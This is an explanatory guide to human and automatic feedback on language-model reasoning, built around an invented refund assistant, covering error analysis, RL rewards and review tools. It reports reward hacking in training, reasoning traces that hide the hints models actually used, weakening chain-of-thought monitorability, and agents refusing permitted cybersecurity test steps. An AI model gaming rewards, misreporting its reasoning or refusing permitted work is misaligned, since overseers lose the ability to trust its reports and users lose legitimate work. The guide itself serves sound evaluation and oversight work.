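# Human feedback for improving the reasoning of language models: review tools, automatic judges and the cost of review

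## How a feedback loop for model reasoning works

Human feedback on a language model is a person's recorded judgment of something the model produced, which a developer uses to improve the model's later work. A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The input text, called the prompt, contains the user's question and any instructions and documents the developer has placed before it. Feedback on reasoning concerns the steps that led to the final answer, because an early mistake can make all the later steps wrong, and a model can still reach the right answer through faulty steps.

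Most current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, illustrates these steps with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model that answered immediately suggested a sugar cube, while a model that wrote out its steps first considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the beans. Many models also use tools by writing a request, such as a database lookup, which ordinary software carries out before adding the result to the text.

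The trace is the written record of a model's reasoning steps, any tool calls and its answer for one task. It may not match what happened in the world. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a trace that ends with the model saying a flight has been booked. The flight is booked only if the airline's database holds a reservation.

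### A refund assistant

In this invented example, a shop uses a language model to handle refunds. Customers may return any item within 30 days of delivery. The shop refunds the price minus a 10% restocking fee on electronics, and waives the fee if the item is faulty. On day 24, a customer returns $80 headphones, writing that the left side crackles now and then and that they never much liked them anyway. The model looks up the order, finds the fee clause, concludes that the customer changed their mind, deducts the $8 fee and refunds $72.

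A checker is a program that decides by fixed rules whether an output is correct. It can confirm much of this example, including that day 24 falls within 30 days, that a tenth of 80 is 8, and that the payment system shows $72 going out. But the policy doesn't define "faulty", so no rule settles whether an occasional crackle is a fault. If it is, the shop owes $80. Most readers would probably side with the customer, but a shopkeeper might not. Once someone has decided that the crackle is a fault, they can write $80 into an answer key, and a checker can then compare outputs with that answer, still relying on the person's earlier judgment.

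Anthropic reports a real case of the same kind. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while working on a flight-booking problem from τ2-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks. The automatic test marked the attempt as a failure, but Anthropic considers the solution better for the customer than the expected one, though an airline might disagree.

### The five steps

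Whatever the task, the work of improving the assistant goes round in the same order:

1. Produce outputs. The team runs the assistant on a set of cases, from real customers or written for the purpose, and saves the traces.
2. Judge them. A person, a checker or a second language model (a judge) decides whether each output is right, or which step went wrong.
3. Record the judgments. Each becomes a label on a trace or on one of its steps, ideally with a note of the reason.
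4. Change something.
5. Test again, on the old cases and some new ones, and compare.

In the headphones example, a reviewer might add a step-level label by marking the step where the assistant concluded that the customer had changed their mind, and noting that the assistant overlooked a reported fault. The team then adds a prompt instruction to treat any reported malfunction as a fault, and runs the cases again.

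Recording is the easiest step for teams to skip, but without it the reviewer has fixed only one refund. With fifty labelled traces, the team can count how often the assistant overlooks a reported fault, compare that with its other mistakes, and later check whether the count fell.

Testing again matters because a fix can break something else. The new line about malfunctions may lead the assistant to pay in full when a customer admits to having dropped the headphones in a bath. A model's output also varies from run to run, so one good result after a change is weak evidence that the change worked. Anthropic gives the example of an assistant that succeeds on 75% of attempts. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is about 42% (0.75³), while its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries is over 98%. The lower figure matters more to a shop that wants every customer treated correctly.

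### What the team can change

The prompt is the cheapest thing to change, and often the right one. Husain and Shankar, in *AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of teaching more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, observe that many teams find their model failing to meet preferences that nobody ever wrote down. Their advice is to fix those gaps before building any elaborate automatic scoring. The shop never told the assistant what counts as a fault, so it has little ground for complaint about the $72. (Teams also change the tools and software around the model. For present purposes these go with the prompt, because they alter what the model has to work with and leave the model itself alone.)

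Changing the test set doesn't make the assistant better or worse, but it alters what the team can see. The headphones case goes into the set so that the mistake will show up if it returns. The set should also include a customer who simply dislikes a working pair and does owe the fee, or the team will end up rewarding an assistant that never charges anyone. Anthropic met this problem when it tested web search in its own product. Tests that only cover questions where the model should search push it towards searching for nearly everything. Husain and Shankar warn that when the test set changes, this month's score may no longer be comparable with last month's.

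The third candidate is the judge, or whatever else does the scoring. A low score can come from poor reasoning or poor marking, and a team can't tell which from the score alone. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether a model can reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher looked into the failures and found that the grader had rejected 96.12 because the key held 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. With those faults fixed and less restrictive software around it, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic does not break down how much each change contributed.

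The model itself changes only when its weights change. The weights are the numbers inside it that determine which token it is likely to produce next.

### How training changes a model

Developers set a model's weights in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to make the actual next token more probable. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, point out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions. Models therefore need further training to follow instructions.

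Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on narrower material. In supervised fine-tuning, that material is examples of the behaviour the developer wants. The shop might collect two thousand well-handled refunds and train the model to reproduce them. This works for the kinds of cases the examples cover, and someone has to supply the examples.

Reinforcement learning needs a score in place of an example. The model makes several attempts at a task, something scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more probable. The score is the reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used a version in which the model produces 16 outputs for each question and the algorithm compares each output with the rest of its group:

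advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, while other terms in the formula limit how much the model can change. If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

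This scheme assigns a single advantage to the whole output. An assistant that refunds $80 because it overlooked the fee clause gets the same +1.73 as one that read the clause and recognised the fault. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) identifies this as a limit of rewards that depend only on the final result, since they show whether the output succeeded but not where the reasoning went wrong. A reviewer's step-level labels provide that information.

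Over the past decade, the source of the reward has shifted from people toward automatic checks and other models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by showing people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, and asking which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices by giving each clip a number. In the basic formula, a clip that scores one point higher than the other should be preferred about 73% of the time. People judged less than 1% of what the programs did, and the reward model scored the rest. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to general instruction-following. Forty contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. People preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to those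 from the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek-AI later replaced the reward model with fixed rules that compared answers with a key or ran code against tests. It had observed reward hacking, in which models in long training runs learn to raise the reward model's score without doing the task better. For helpfulness in general requests, it kept a reward model but trained it on preferences from another language model, DeepSeek-V3. In March 2026, *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* described training on automatically checked answers as the dominant approach for reasoning models.

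### How much of the judging people do

A shop with forty refunds a week can have a person judge every output. Husain and Shankar recommend a similar routine for a team that is starting out, in which one person who knows the users spends half an hour reading 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change. The great advantage is that a reader can notice problems nobody had thought to look for. In their example, a support agent passes refunds to a human, as the policy requires, but the team might realise how frustrating customers find the process only after reading a few of the conversations.

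At four thousand refunds a week, reading everything is out of the question for most shops. An automatic judge can then score all the traces while people judge a sample, to find out how far its verdicts hold up. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, had three experienced annotators check the errors that model judges had flagged in simulated retail support and data-analysis tasks. The annotators agreed with the strongest judge about where the error lay in roughly 88% of cases, and with its explanation in only about 65%. They read only traces with at least one flag, so these figures measure false alarms and say little about errors that the judges missed. A shop copying the method would want to read some unflagged refunds too. (The 2017 work on preferences sits nearest to this arrangement, although there the human sample taught the automatic scorer and did not merely check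 it.)

In a closed loop, people add no new judgments after setup. The model produces outputs, software scores them, an algorithm changes the weights or the prompt, and the cycle repeats. DeepSeek-AI trained a model called R1-Zero this way. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training without anybody grading its reasoning. This is strong evidence that people need not judge every round when a rule can check the answers. Closed loops are also used for tasks without such answers. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains models to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. It combines a model judge's marks on a five-part rubric (a written list of criteria) with a checker's verdicts, weighted nine to one, and includes the checker to limit reward hacking.

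Even so, people chose R1-Zero's problems and marking rules, and decided to reward only a correct final answer and a set format. A closed loop never revises such choices, so any mistakes in them remain. τ-bench, the predecessor of the test with the loophole, scores an assistant by comparing the final state of a database with the state the task's author expected. Princeton's *Benchmark* page reports known faults in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks. In some, according to Princeton, the answer key contradicts the written policy, for instance by requiring the assistant to cancel a flight that the policy forbids it to cancel.

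Such faults may matter more as models improve. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, reported in 2026 that leading models routinely pass 80% of the tasks in its established customer-service domains at the first attempt. As a model comes to pass nearly all the sound tasks, faulty tasks make up a growing share of its apparent failures, and training on those failures teaches it to match the wrong answers in the key. If the shop's answer key wrongly lists $72 for the headphones, the assistant will learn to charge the fee, and its score will rise.

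## Reading outputs and naming the errors

If a reviewer marks each refund right or wrong, the shop gets a failure rate. To fix anything, the team also has to know which mistakes cause the failures, and at the start it rarely knows what to look for. Teams usually find out through error analysis, in which a person reads a sample of traces, describes what went wrong in each, sorts the descriptions into types and counts how many fall into each type.

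The method comes from qualitative social research, where researchers often derive their categories from interview notes instead of choosing them beforehand. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, call this method the most important activity in testing an AI product. They warn that teams who skip it tend to adopt the generic scores that most testing platforms promote, which may have little to do with how their product fails.

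### From notes to types

The simplest sample is a random one. If it reveals few problems, *AI Evals* suggests writing queries that test the limits of the rules in the prompt. If a product has no users yet, the team has to start with invented cases.

Someone who knows the business then reads each trace from the top and writes a free note on the first thing that went wrong. In the headphones case, the fee and the short refund both followed from one wrong conclusion, so three notes on that trace would make one mistake look like three. (Husain and Shankar allow several notes where the failures are independent and the reviewer has time.)

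A useful note describes the specific error, such as "customer reports crackling, assistant treats it as a change of mind". A note like "bad reasoning" is too vague to sort. The note should also leave out why the mistake happened. *AI Evals* advises putting off causes until the team has decided which problems to fix, because reviewers who don't stop to diagnose write better notes and get through more traces. It also advises recording problems that aren't the model's fault, since they still affect the customer. Its example is a support agent that tells a customer their order has shipped but gives no tracking link, perhaps because it has no way to fetch one.

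Next the reviewer groups similar notes and names each group. A language model can propose the groups, but someone has to check them against the notes. *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader* (Bakshi, 2025), a student's account of Husain and Shankar's course, describes a lesson in which ChatGPT's first grouping left out one type of error, cases where the assistant had failed to call a tool.

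The reviewer stops reading when new traces no longer add an error type or change an existing one, which qualitative researchers call theoretical saturation. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, recommend reading at least 100 traces, and more if the reviewer is still learning from them. They advise reviewing the first 30 without AI suggestions, because seeing them early can bias the reviewer's judgment. After that, a coding agent can search the remaining traces for similar failures while the reviewer accepts or rejects each suggestion. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, describes a tool that updates the list of types as the reviewer annotates, searches earlier traces for each new type, and picks the next trace to read.

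The figures of 30 and 100 are rules of thumb from Husain and Shankar, who have taught and consulted on this a great deal. They describe their advice as opinions about what works in most cases, and they offer no controlled comparison with other figures, such as 20 and 60.

### A hundred refunds

Suppose the shop's owner reads 100 refunds drawn at random from a week's 4,000 and finds 40 wrong. (All the numbers here are invented.)

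| First error | Traces | A typical note | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads the policy | 18 | Crackling treated as a change of mind | Define "faulty" in the prompt, with examples |
| Slips in arithmetic | 12 | 10% of $129 given as $12 | Have ordinary code calculate the refund |
| Lacks a fact | 7 | No delivery date, so it refused the return | Connect the courier's delivery records |
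| Other | 3 | Replied in Spanish to an English message | Nothing yet; keep the notes |

Rewriting the prompt could help with the 18 policy errors. It wouldn't reliably fix the arithmetic, which a few lines of code would get right every time, and it can't supply a delivery date that the assistant has no access to.

The largest group is worth rereading before anyone edits the prompt, because it may contain more than one kind of error. In perhaps 11 of the 18 outputs, the model overlooks a reported fault, and in the other 7 it charges the electronics fee on phone cases and cable ties. Each error needs its own sentence in the prompt, and a single instruction to "read the policy carefully" would probably fix neither.

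Counting only first errors also hides some of the later ones. Suppose the assistant gathers the facts, then applies the policy, then does the sum. Leaving aside the three odd cases, 72 traces reached the sum without an earlier error, and 12 of them (about 17%) went wrong there. If the new prompt fixes all 18 policy errors, those traces will reach the sum too, and at the same rate about 3 of them will go wrong there. The shop can expect failures to fall from 40 to about 25, rather than to 22.

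The most common error may not be the one to fix first. If a misread policy costs the customer $8 on average, the 18 cases come to $144. Twelve arithmetic slips of about a dollar each come to $12. But if each missing fact leads the assistant to refuse a valid $60 return, those seven cases cost customers $420. The ranking by frequency is also uncertain. At the usual 95% confidence level, 18 cases in a random 100 traces are compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 27%, and 12 cases with a rate of about 7% to 20%, so arithmetic slips could easily be the most common error in the next hundred traces.

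### Errors that the sample missed

None of the owner's 100 traces shows a refund going to the wrong card, but the error could still be happening. If 3% of all refunds went to the wrong card, the chance of seeing no such error in 100 randomly drawn traces would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance would be about 37%.

Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the rule of three. After n random cases with no sign of an error, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. The rule comes from asking which rate p would leave only a 5% chance of seeing nothing:

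(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n for small p

For the shop, a 3% limit on 4,000 weekly refunds could mean up to 120 a week going to the wrong card. Lowering the limit to 1% would require reading 300 traces and finding no cases. Saturation is therefore reasonable evidence that the reviewer has seen the common errors, but it doesn't rule out others. For an error this serious, the owner would do better to have a checker compare the card on every refund with the card on the order.

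The rule also needs a random sample, but Husain and Shankar (2026) advise assembling a diverse one that covers different users and kinds of task. A diverse pool should turn up unusual errors sooner, but its error rates don't represent those of the whole business. If returns from abroad are 2% of refunds and 20% of the pool, the pool overweights their errors tenfold. Traces that an agent picked because they looked suspicious are also unrepresentative. A team can read these selected traces alongside random ones, as long as it calculates percentages only from the random ones.

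### Criteria that change during grading

So far the owner has worked without a written rubric, and Husain calls writing one before looking at any data a common mistake. The reason, according to *AI Evals*, is that reviewers with a checklist concentrate on its items and overlook other problems. A small study supports the advice.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic pass-or-fail tests for a prompt's outputs. GPT-4 proposes criteria in plain language based on the prompt, and the developer can edit, delete or add to them. For each criterion, GPT-4 then writes several candidate tests, either as Python code or as instructions for a model judge. Meanwhile, the developer grades sample outputs with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and EvalGen keeps the candidate for each criterion that agrees best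 with those grades. It then reports the selected tests' coverage (the share of bad outputs they reject) and false failure rate (the share of good outputs they reject).

The researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses criteria without human input. On 100 product descriptions that two of the researchers had graded by hand, both tools' tests rejected 39% of the good descriptions, which is too many for the tests to run unattended. EvalGen's four tests caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. On 84 sets of notes extracted from medical calls, both tools caught 33% of the bad notes, EvalGen with three tests and SPADE with five. EvalGen had only 16 grades per task, while SPADE had all of them. Human input seems to have helped partly by removing tests that nobody wanted, such as one for neutral tone in the medical notes.

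The more important finding is that seeing outputs changed how some practitioners wanted to grade them. Nine practitioners each had up to 40 minutes to build tests with the tool, in most cases for a prompt that picks out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't imagined, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had begun by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to pass outputs where most of the items were proper nouns. Another participant had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only "#Nike", which the rule against hashtags hadn't settled. One participant twice failed an output they didn't consider bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

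Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they develop those criteria by grading. Even the two participants who graded some outputs before choosing any criteria kept revising them afterwards. The researchers conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before looking at outputs. They also doubt that longer sessions would have helped, because participants were adapting their criteria to this particular model's outputs, and a new model or prompt would start the process again.

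The study had nine volunteers, recruited on Twitter, so it can't establish that reviewers' criteria drift on every task. Some criteria are fixed before anyone reads a trace, such as whether the model correctly gives a tenth of 80 as 8. But the result fits earlier research on teachers, who often revise a marking scheme as they see which mistakes their students make, and reviewers judging how a model handles refunds probably do the same.

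The shop does best to treat a rubric written in advance as a draft, but changing it can mean rereading traces that already have labels. Suppose that at trace 60 the owner notices the assistant refusing a return on day 31 without mentioning the manufacturer's warranty, and decides that this counts as an error. The labels on the first 59 traces follow a different rule. Unless the owner rereads those traces, the error will appear to have begun at trace 60. If the team also changed the prompt that week, it may blame the new prompt.

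There is still a case for fixing some criteria early. The two participants who went from "all" to "most" may have been correcting a rule that was too strict, or they may have relaxed it to fit what the model could do. We can't tell which from the study. A reviewer who has read a hundred curt replies can also stop noticing that they are curt. Where the law or a promise to customers sets the standard, the team should write it down before reading any outputs and keep to it. The team should also keep the criteria fixed while comparing two versions of the assistant, and save any changes for the next round.

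### How far to trust the written reasoning

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the answer, and several experiments show that it sometimes doesn't. Much of a model's computation happens inside the network between one token and the next and never appears in the text. When the assistant writes that the customer changed their mind and then deducts the fee, that statement may not be the reason for the deduction, though a reviewer would naturally assume it is.

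Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong answer. The hints included a citation of a Stanford professor, a statement that the model had chosen that answer in a previous conversation, and a claim that the answer came from unauthorized access to the answer key. With written hints of this kind, models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Young then used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

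The models acknowledged the hint in about 70% of those cases. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. Models acknowledged the hint about the answer key 79% of the time, the one about the professor 54%, and the one about the supposed earlier answer only 36%. A customer who writes that "your colleague already promised me the full amount" gives a similar hint. The assistant might then pay the $80 and give only the crackle as its reason.

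These percentages are less certain than they look. A second automatic method gave 83% on the same cases, and Young had no hand-labelled sample to show which figure was closer to the truth. The hints were also more explicit than those in earlier experiments, which may have made the models more likely to mention them. A cruder keyword count found words about the hint in roughly 88% of the reasoning but only 29% of the final answers, a gap too large for such details to explain. A reviewer who reads only the reply to the customer will miss a good deal that the reasoning shows.

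Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same problem in ordinary questions, without artificial, planted hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that make the same comparison in both directions, so the correct answer is yes to one and no to the other. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. In the trace the researchers show, it reasoned correctly from the hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In the trace shown for that question, its reason was that "south" means little for places on different continents.

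Most reviewers would accept either trace on its own. The contradiction shows only when someone compares the two, which a person working through a sample of unrelated refunds never does. The researchers counted only large and systematic contradictions, and found them in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Some of these cases are probably innocent, because a different wording leads the model to recall different facts. But for the median model, the argument changed without such a change of facts in 18% of the contradictory pairs.

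Correct answers can also come with reasoning that doesn't support them. One problem from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates, asked for every whole number n for which a certain equation has a solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried a single case for n = 2, wrote that it had examined the constraints carefully, and concluded that only n = 1 works. The answer was right, but the written reasoning contained no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is often more useful for rejecting bad outputs than for certifying good ones. The owner should therefore read some of the 60 correct refunds as closely as the 40 wrong ones, and shouldn't take a tidy explanation as proof that the assistant will handle the next customer well.

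The evaluation group METR is more optimistic, arguing in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that traces may hold enough information for developers to monitor models, even if not everything in them should be taken at face value. METR gave three models mathematics problems too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Many of the clues took some work to decode; one email exchange, for example, gave the answer as 4 more than the solution to a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta. In 21,272 runs where the model couldn't use the clue without writing out its steps, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly neither showed those steps nor mentioned the clue.

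METR's standard was looser than Young's, since a trace could pass if it laid out the main steps but left out that they came from a clue. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues. The two results are still compatible, because a model can use a hint that states the answer with little need to write about it, but needs to work through the steps in writing when a clue takes several steps to decode.

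The shop can expect something similar. Totalling a return of five items with two different fees takes written steps, at least for a weaker model, so an error should show in the trace. Deciding whether a crackle is a fault may take no written steps, and the explanation may only justify a decision the model has already made. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so fewer tasks need written steps as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. METR's figures come from models released by mid-2025 and may make current models look easier to monitor than they are.

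A reviewer can still identify many errors by reading a trace. If the assistant writes that day 24 falls outside a 30-day window, the statement is false regardless of what the network computed internally, and the reviewer is right to mark it. The software's log records which tools the assistant called and what they returned, so the reviewer can also mark an error when the assistant claims a lookup it never made. The reviewer can also check whether the refund decision follows from the steps before it.

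Finding out what caused the answer takes an experiment. As in these studies, the shop can change one thing and run the case again. For example, the owner might delete the customer's remark about never much liking the headphones, then run each version ten times. If the refund is usually $72 with the remark and $80 without it, the remark lowered the refund, even if the assistant's reasoning mentions only the fee clause.

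## Choosing and setting up a review tool

The shop's owner can keep the first hundred labels in a spreadsheet, with a row for each trace. Meridian Labs' *Validation*, a guide to checking automatic transcript searches against people's labels, describes a similarly simple file, with one column for the trace's identifier and another for the expected verdict. A spreadsheet becomes awkward when a second reviewer joins, the prompt changes every week, or the traces get long. A single trace from an agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in a series of steps, can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*.

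A review tool handles the clerical work. It stores each trace with the model and prompt versions that produced it, queues the traces, and shows the reviewer the evidence for each one. It then saves the label and any correction, and exports them in a format that tests or training runs can use.

### What a review record contains

An invented record for the headphones refund might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
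|---|---|
| Trace and time | R-2041, 3 March, 10:52 |
| Versions | Model release of 9 February, prompt 12, refund policy 4 |
| Customer's message | Left side crackles now and then; never much liked them anyway |
| Tool results | Headphones, $80, delivered 24 days ago |
| Model's output | Five reasoning steps and a reply offering $72 |
| Outcome | Payment system sent $72 |
| Reviewer and rubric | Owner, 5 March, rubric 2 |
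| Verdict | Fail |
| First wrong step | Step 3: concludes that the customer changed their mind |
| Error type and note | Overlooks a reported fault. "Crackling counts as a fault." |
| Correction | Refund $80 |
| Model's suggested verdict | Pass (hidden until the owner had decided) |
| Later changes | 6 March, owner: error type was "misreads the policy"; split that type in two |

Software should fill in everything down to the outcome, because people forget to copy version numbers. If every label records the prompt and rubric versions, the team can see when the marking rules changed along with the prompt and which older traces to re-mark before comparing results.

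The reviewer also needs to see what the model saw. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends understanding how a task is scored, which settings and tools the model had, and everything it read, including error messages. Its example is AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. AgentHarm's error messages contained a folder path with the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested. Researchers noticed this only later, and a reviewer who saw only the model's replies could not have noticed it.

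For a refund, the evidence includes the delivery date the lookup returned and the policy in force on the day of the refund. If the shop changed its policy on 1 March and the screen shows the current text, the reviewer will mark correct February refunds as wrong.

The review tool should hide the parts of the trace that reviewers don't need, such as the customer's address when they are judging whether a crackle is a fault. Dubois and colleagues include removing sensitive and personal information as part of preparing logs.

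Labels also need a history, because reviewers change their minds. In a spreadsheet, the new verdict replaces the old one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has an open-source framework for testing models, Inspect, that keeps both. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, when someone changes a score, Inspect records the new value with its author and the reason, then recalculates the totals.

### General annotation tools

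General annotation tools let a team design a labelling form for almost any kind of data. Label Studio, a widely known example, can run on the team's own computers, which helps if customer data must stay on the organisation's systems. In its tutorial for agent traces, each trace is one labelling task, with the identifier, time and model version attached so that the team can filter the queue. Reviewers can rate how serious a failure is and write what the model should have done at a particular step, and the team can load its policy documents alongside the traces.

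The drawback is that the traces have to be imported from elsewhere. HumanSignal, the company behind Label Studio, provides scripts that import them from three popular logging services, but someone has to run the scripts and check that the version numbers are preserved. Some features also cost money. The template for live conversations with a model, described in HumanSignal's *Fine-Tune an Agent with an LLM*, requires the paid Enterprise edition, while the free edition has simpler chat templates. The tool is still under development, and HumanSignal's *Label Studio Wrapped 2025* describes plans for 2026 that focus on evaluating systems and managing experts' work.

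Argilla is a similar tool, but its original developers have moved on to other projects. They promise bug fixes but no new features, and are looking for people to take the project over. Teams already using it have no urgent reason to switch, but a team starting now would probably do better with a tool that is still gaining features, such as the annotation tool Potato. According to Potato's *Release Notes*, version 2.6.1 added versioned datasets, ways to evaluate agents and automatic calibration of model judges.

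### Tools that log a running application

LangSmith and Langfuse record an application's traces as it runs, so a reviewer can open the traces of yesterday's refunds without anyone copying them over. Both let the team send chosen traces to a queue, where reviewers score each one on criteria the team sets and move to the next with a keystroke.

LangSmith has the more detailed controls for groups of reviewers. According to LangChain's *Use annotation queues*, a team can require several reviewers for each item, name who they must be, and let one person reserve an item so that two people don't do the same work. A rule can send traces to the queue automatically, for instance when a customer has given a low score. Reviewers can't see one another's scores, which keeps the judgments independent, but they can all see the comments, so a comment like "clearly a fault, should be $80" reveals one reviewer's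 judgment to the next.

Langfuse is more flexible about what goes into the queue. Its *Annotation Queues* describes queues that hold whole traces, single operations within a trace, or sessions made up of several traces. Reviewers can add a corrected output, and the software can measure how often a model judge agrees with them. Other programs can also read from and write to the queues, so a team can build its own review page. That is a small job with current coding agents, and the shop's page could show only the order, the relevant policy clause and the reply. Langfuse's *Changelog* lists several releases within a few days, so the software is actively maintained.

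Services like LangSmith often delete traces after a set period. By default, adding a trace to a LangSmith queue by hand or labelling it does not extend that period. Traces that an automatic rule adds are stored longer, unless someone turns that off. A team could therefore return to a label months later and find that its trace has been deleted, so the shop should export what it wants to keep.

### Tools for examining test transcripts

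The third group grew out of research on what models can do. Inspect runs a model on a set of test cases and logs each case's input, output, target answer and score, along with the settings of the run. It can export those settings to a file and repeat the run from that file, which makes it the strongest of these tools for tracing a label back to the system that produced the output. It is in active development, and UK AISI has published a long list of recent fixes.

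Its viewer helps reviewers catch scoring errors. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* gives the example of a scorer that treats "1,242" and "1242.00" as different answers. If the log includes the answer the scorer extracted, a reviewer can filter for failures and spot such mistakes quickly. Otherwise, they would see only "incorrect" and have to read each output to find out why.

Long transcripts also need a search that does more than match words. Dubois and colleagues ran agents on 40 cybersecurity challenges, ten times each, and the scores were unexpectedly low. They read a few transcripts and found agents refusing steps as too dangerous. Searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found some more refusals but missed others, because the models worded their refusals in many different ways. If the shop searched for "faulty", it would also miss customers who wrote "crackles".

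Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, uses a language model for this kind of search. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes an analysis in which a query selects 100 transcripts, a model summarises the mistakes in each one separately, and a final model call sorts the summaries into five to ten groups. A coding agent writes the plan, and a person can read each step and optionally approve it before it runs. People can also add their own labels, with explanations that cite passages in the trace. Transluce warns that a model asked to compare two traces is likely to report a difference even when none exists, so it treats such comparisons as a source of hypotheses. The tool has changed quickly, and in *Rubric Refinement* Transluce no longer recommends its earlier method, in which an agent helped the user refine a rubric, as the main way to work.

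A team can switch to another kind of tool later. Docent can import Inspect's logs, according to Transluce's *Inspect*, and Inspect Scout, the tool behind the two-column file, reads traces from both Inspect and LangSmith, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*. It is sensible to start where the traces already are. The shop, with a live assistant and one or two reviewers, would start with LangSmith or Langfuse, and a research group comparing models on fixed tests would start with Inspect. A hospital with thirty doctors to organise and records that can't leave its network has good reason to accept the extra work of Label Studio.

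Whatever it chooses, the team should label five traces, export them and load them into the test that will use them before it labels five hundred, because the export format can change unexpectedly. Braintrust, another logging service, exports a verdict as the plain word "pass" when the team has one review field, but puts it inside a structured record once the team adds a second, according to its *Human review output format*. A script that looks for the plain word may then count every refund as a failure.

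### What the reviewer marks

Reviewers work fastest when they give one verdict on the whole answer and slowest when they label every step. Marking only the first wrong step, as in error analysis, is a good compromise, because the reviewer has to find that step anyway to explain the verdict. For long traces, Dubois and colleagues suggest that reading about five turns either side of a moment of interest can be more helpful than reading everything. A person or a tool has to find that moment first.

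Reviewers can give even more specific feedback by highlighting a span of text, such as one false sentence in a long reply. This works well for factual errors, where the rest of the paragraph may be fine, but poorly for omissions, because there is no text to highlight when the assistant has failed to mention a warranty. Two reviewers often highlight slightly different words for the same error, and the team then has to decide whether to count that as agreement.

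The review tool may limit what feedback a team can collect. In LangSmith, reviewers can score a whole conversation but can attach reviewer notes only to a single run within it. A team that wants reviewers to explain their scores should check for such limits before adding conversations to the queue.

#### Pass or fail, a scale, or a comparison

A pass-or-fail rating forces the reviewer to decide whether the output was acceptable, and no finer scale makes sense for a refund amount. A five-point scale lets the reviewer mark down a reply that was correct but cold. But one reviewer may give a 3 where another gives a 4, and the shop can't tell what to fix when the average moves from 3.4 to 3.6. If the owner wants to track coldness, a separate yes-or-no question about tone would be clearer.

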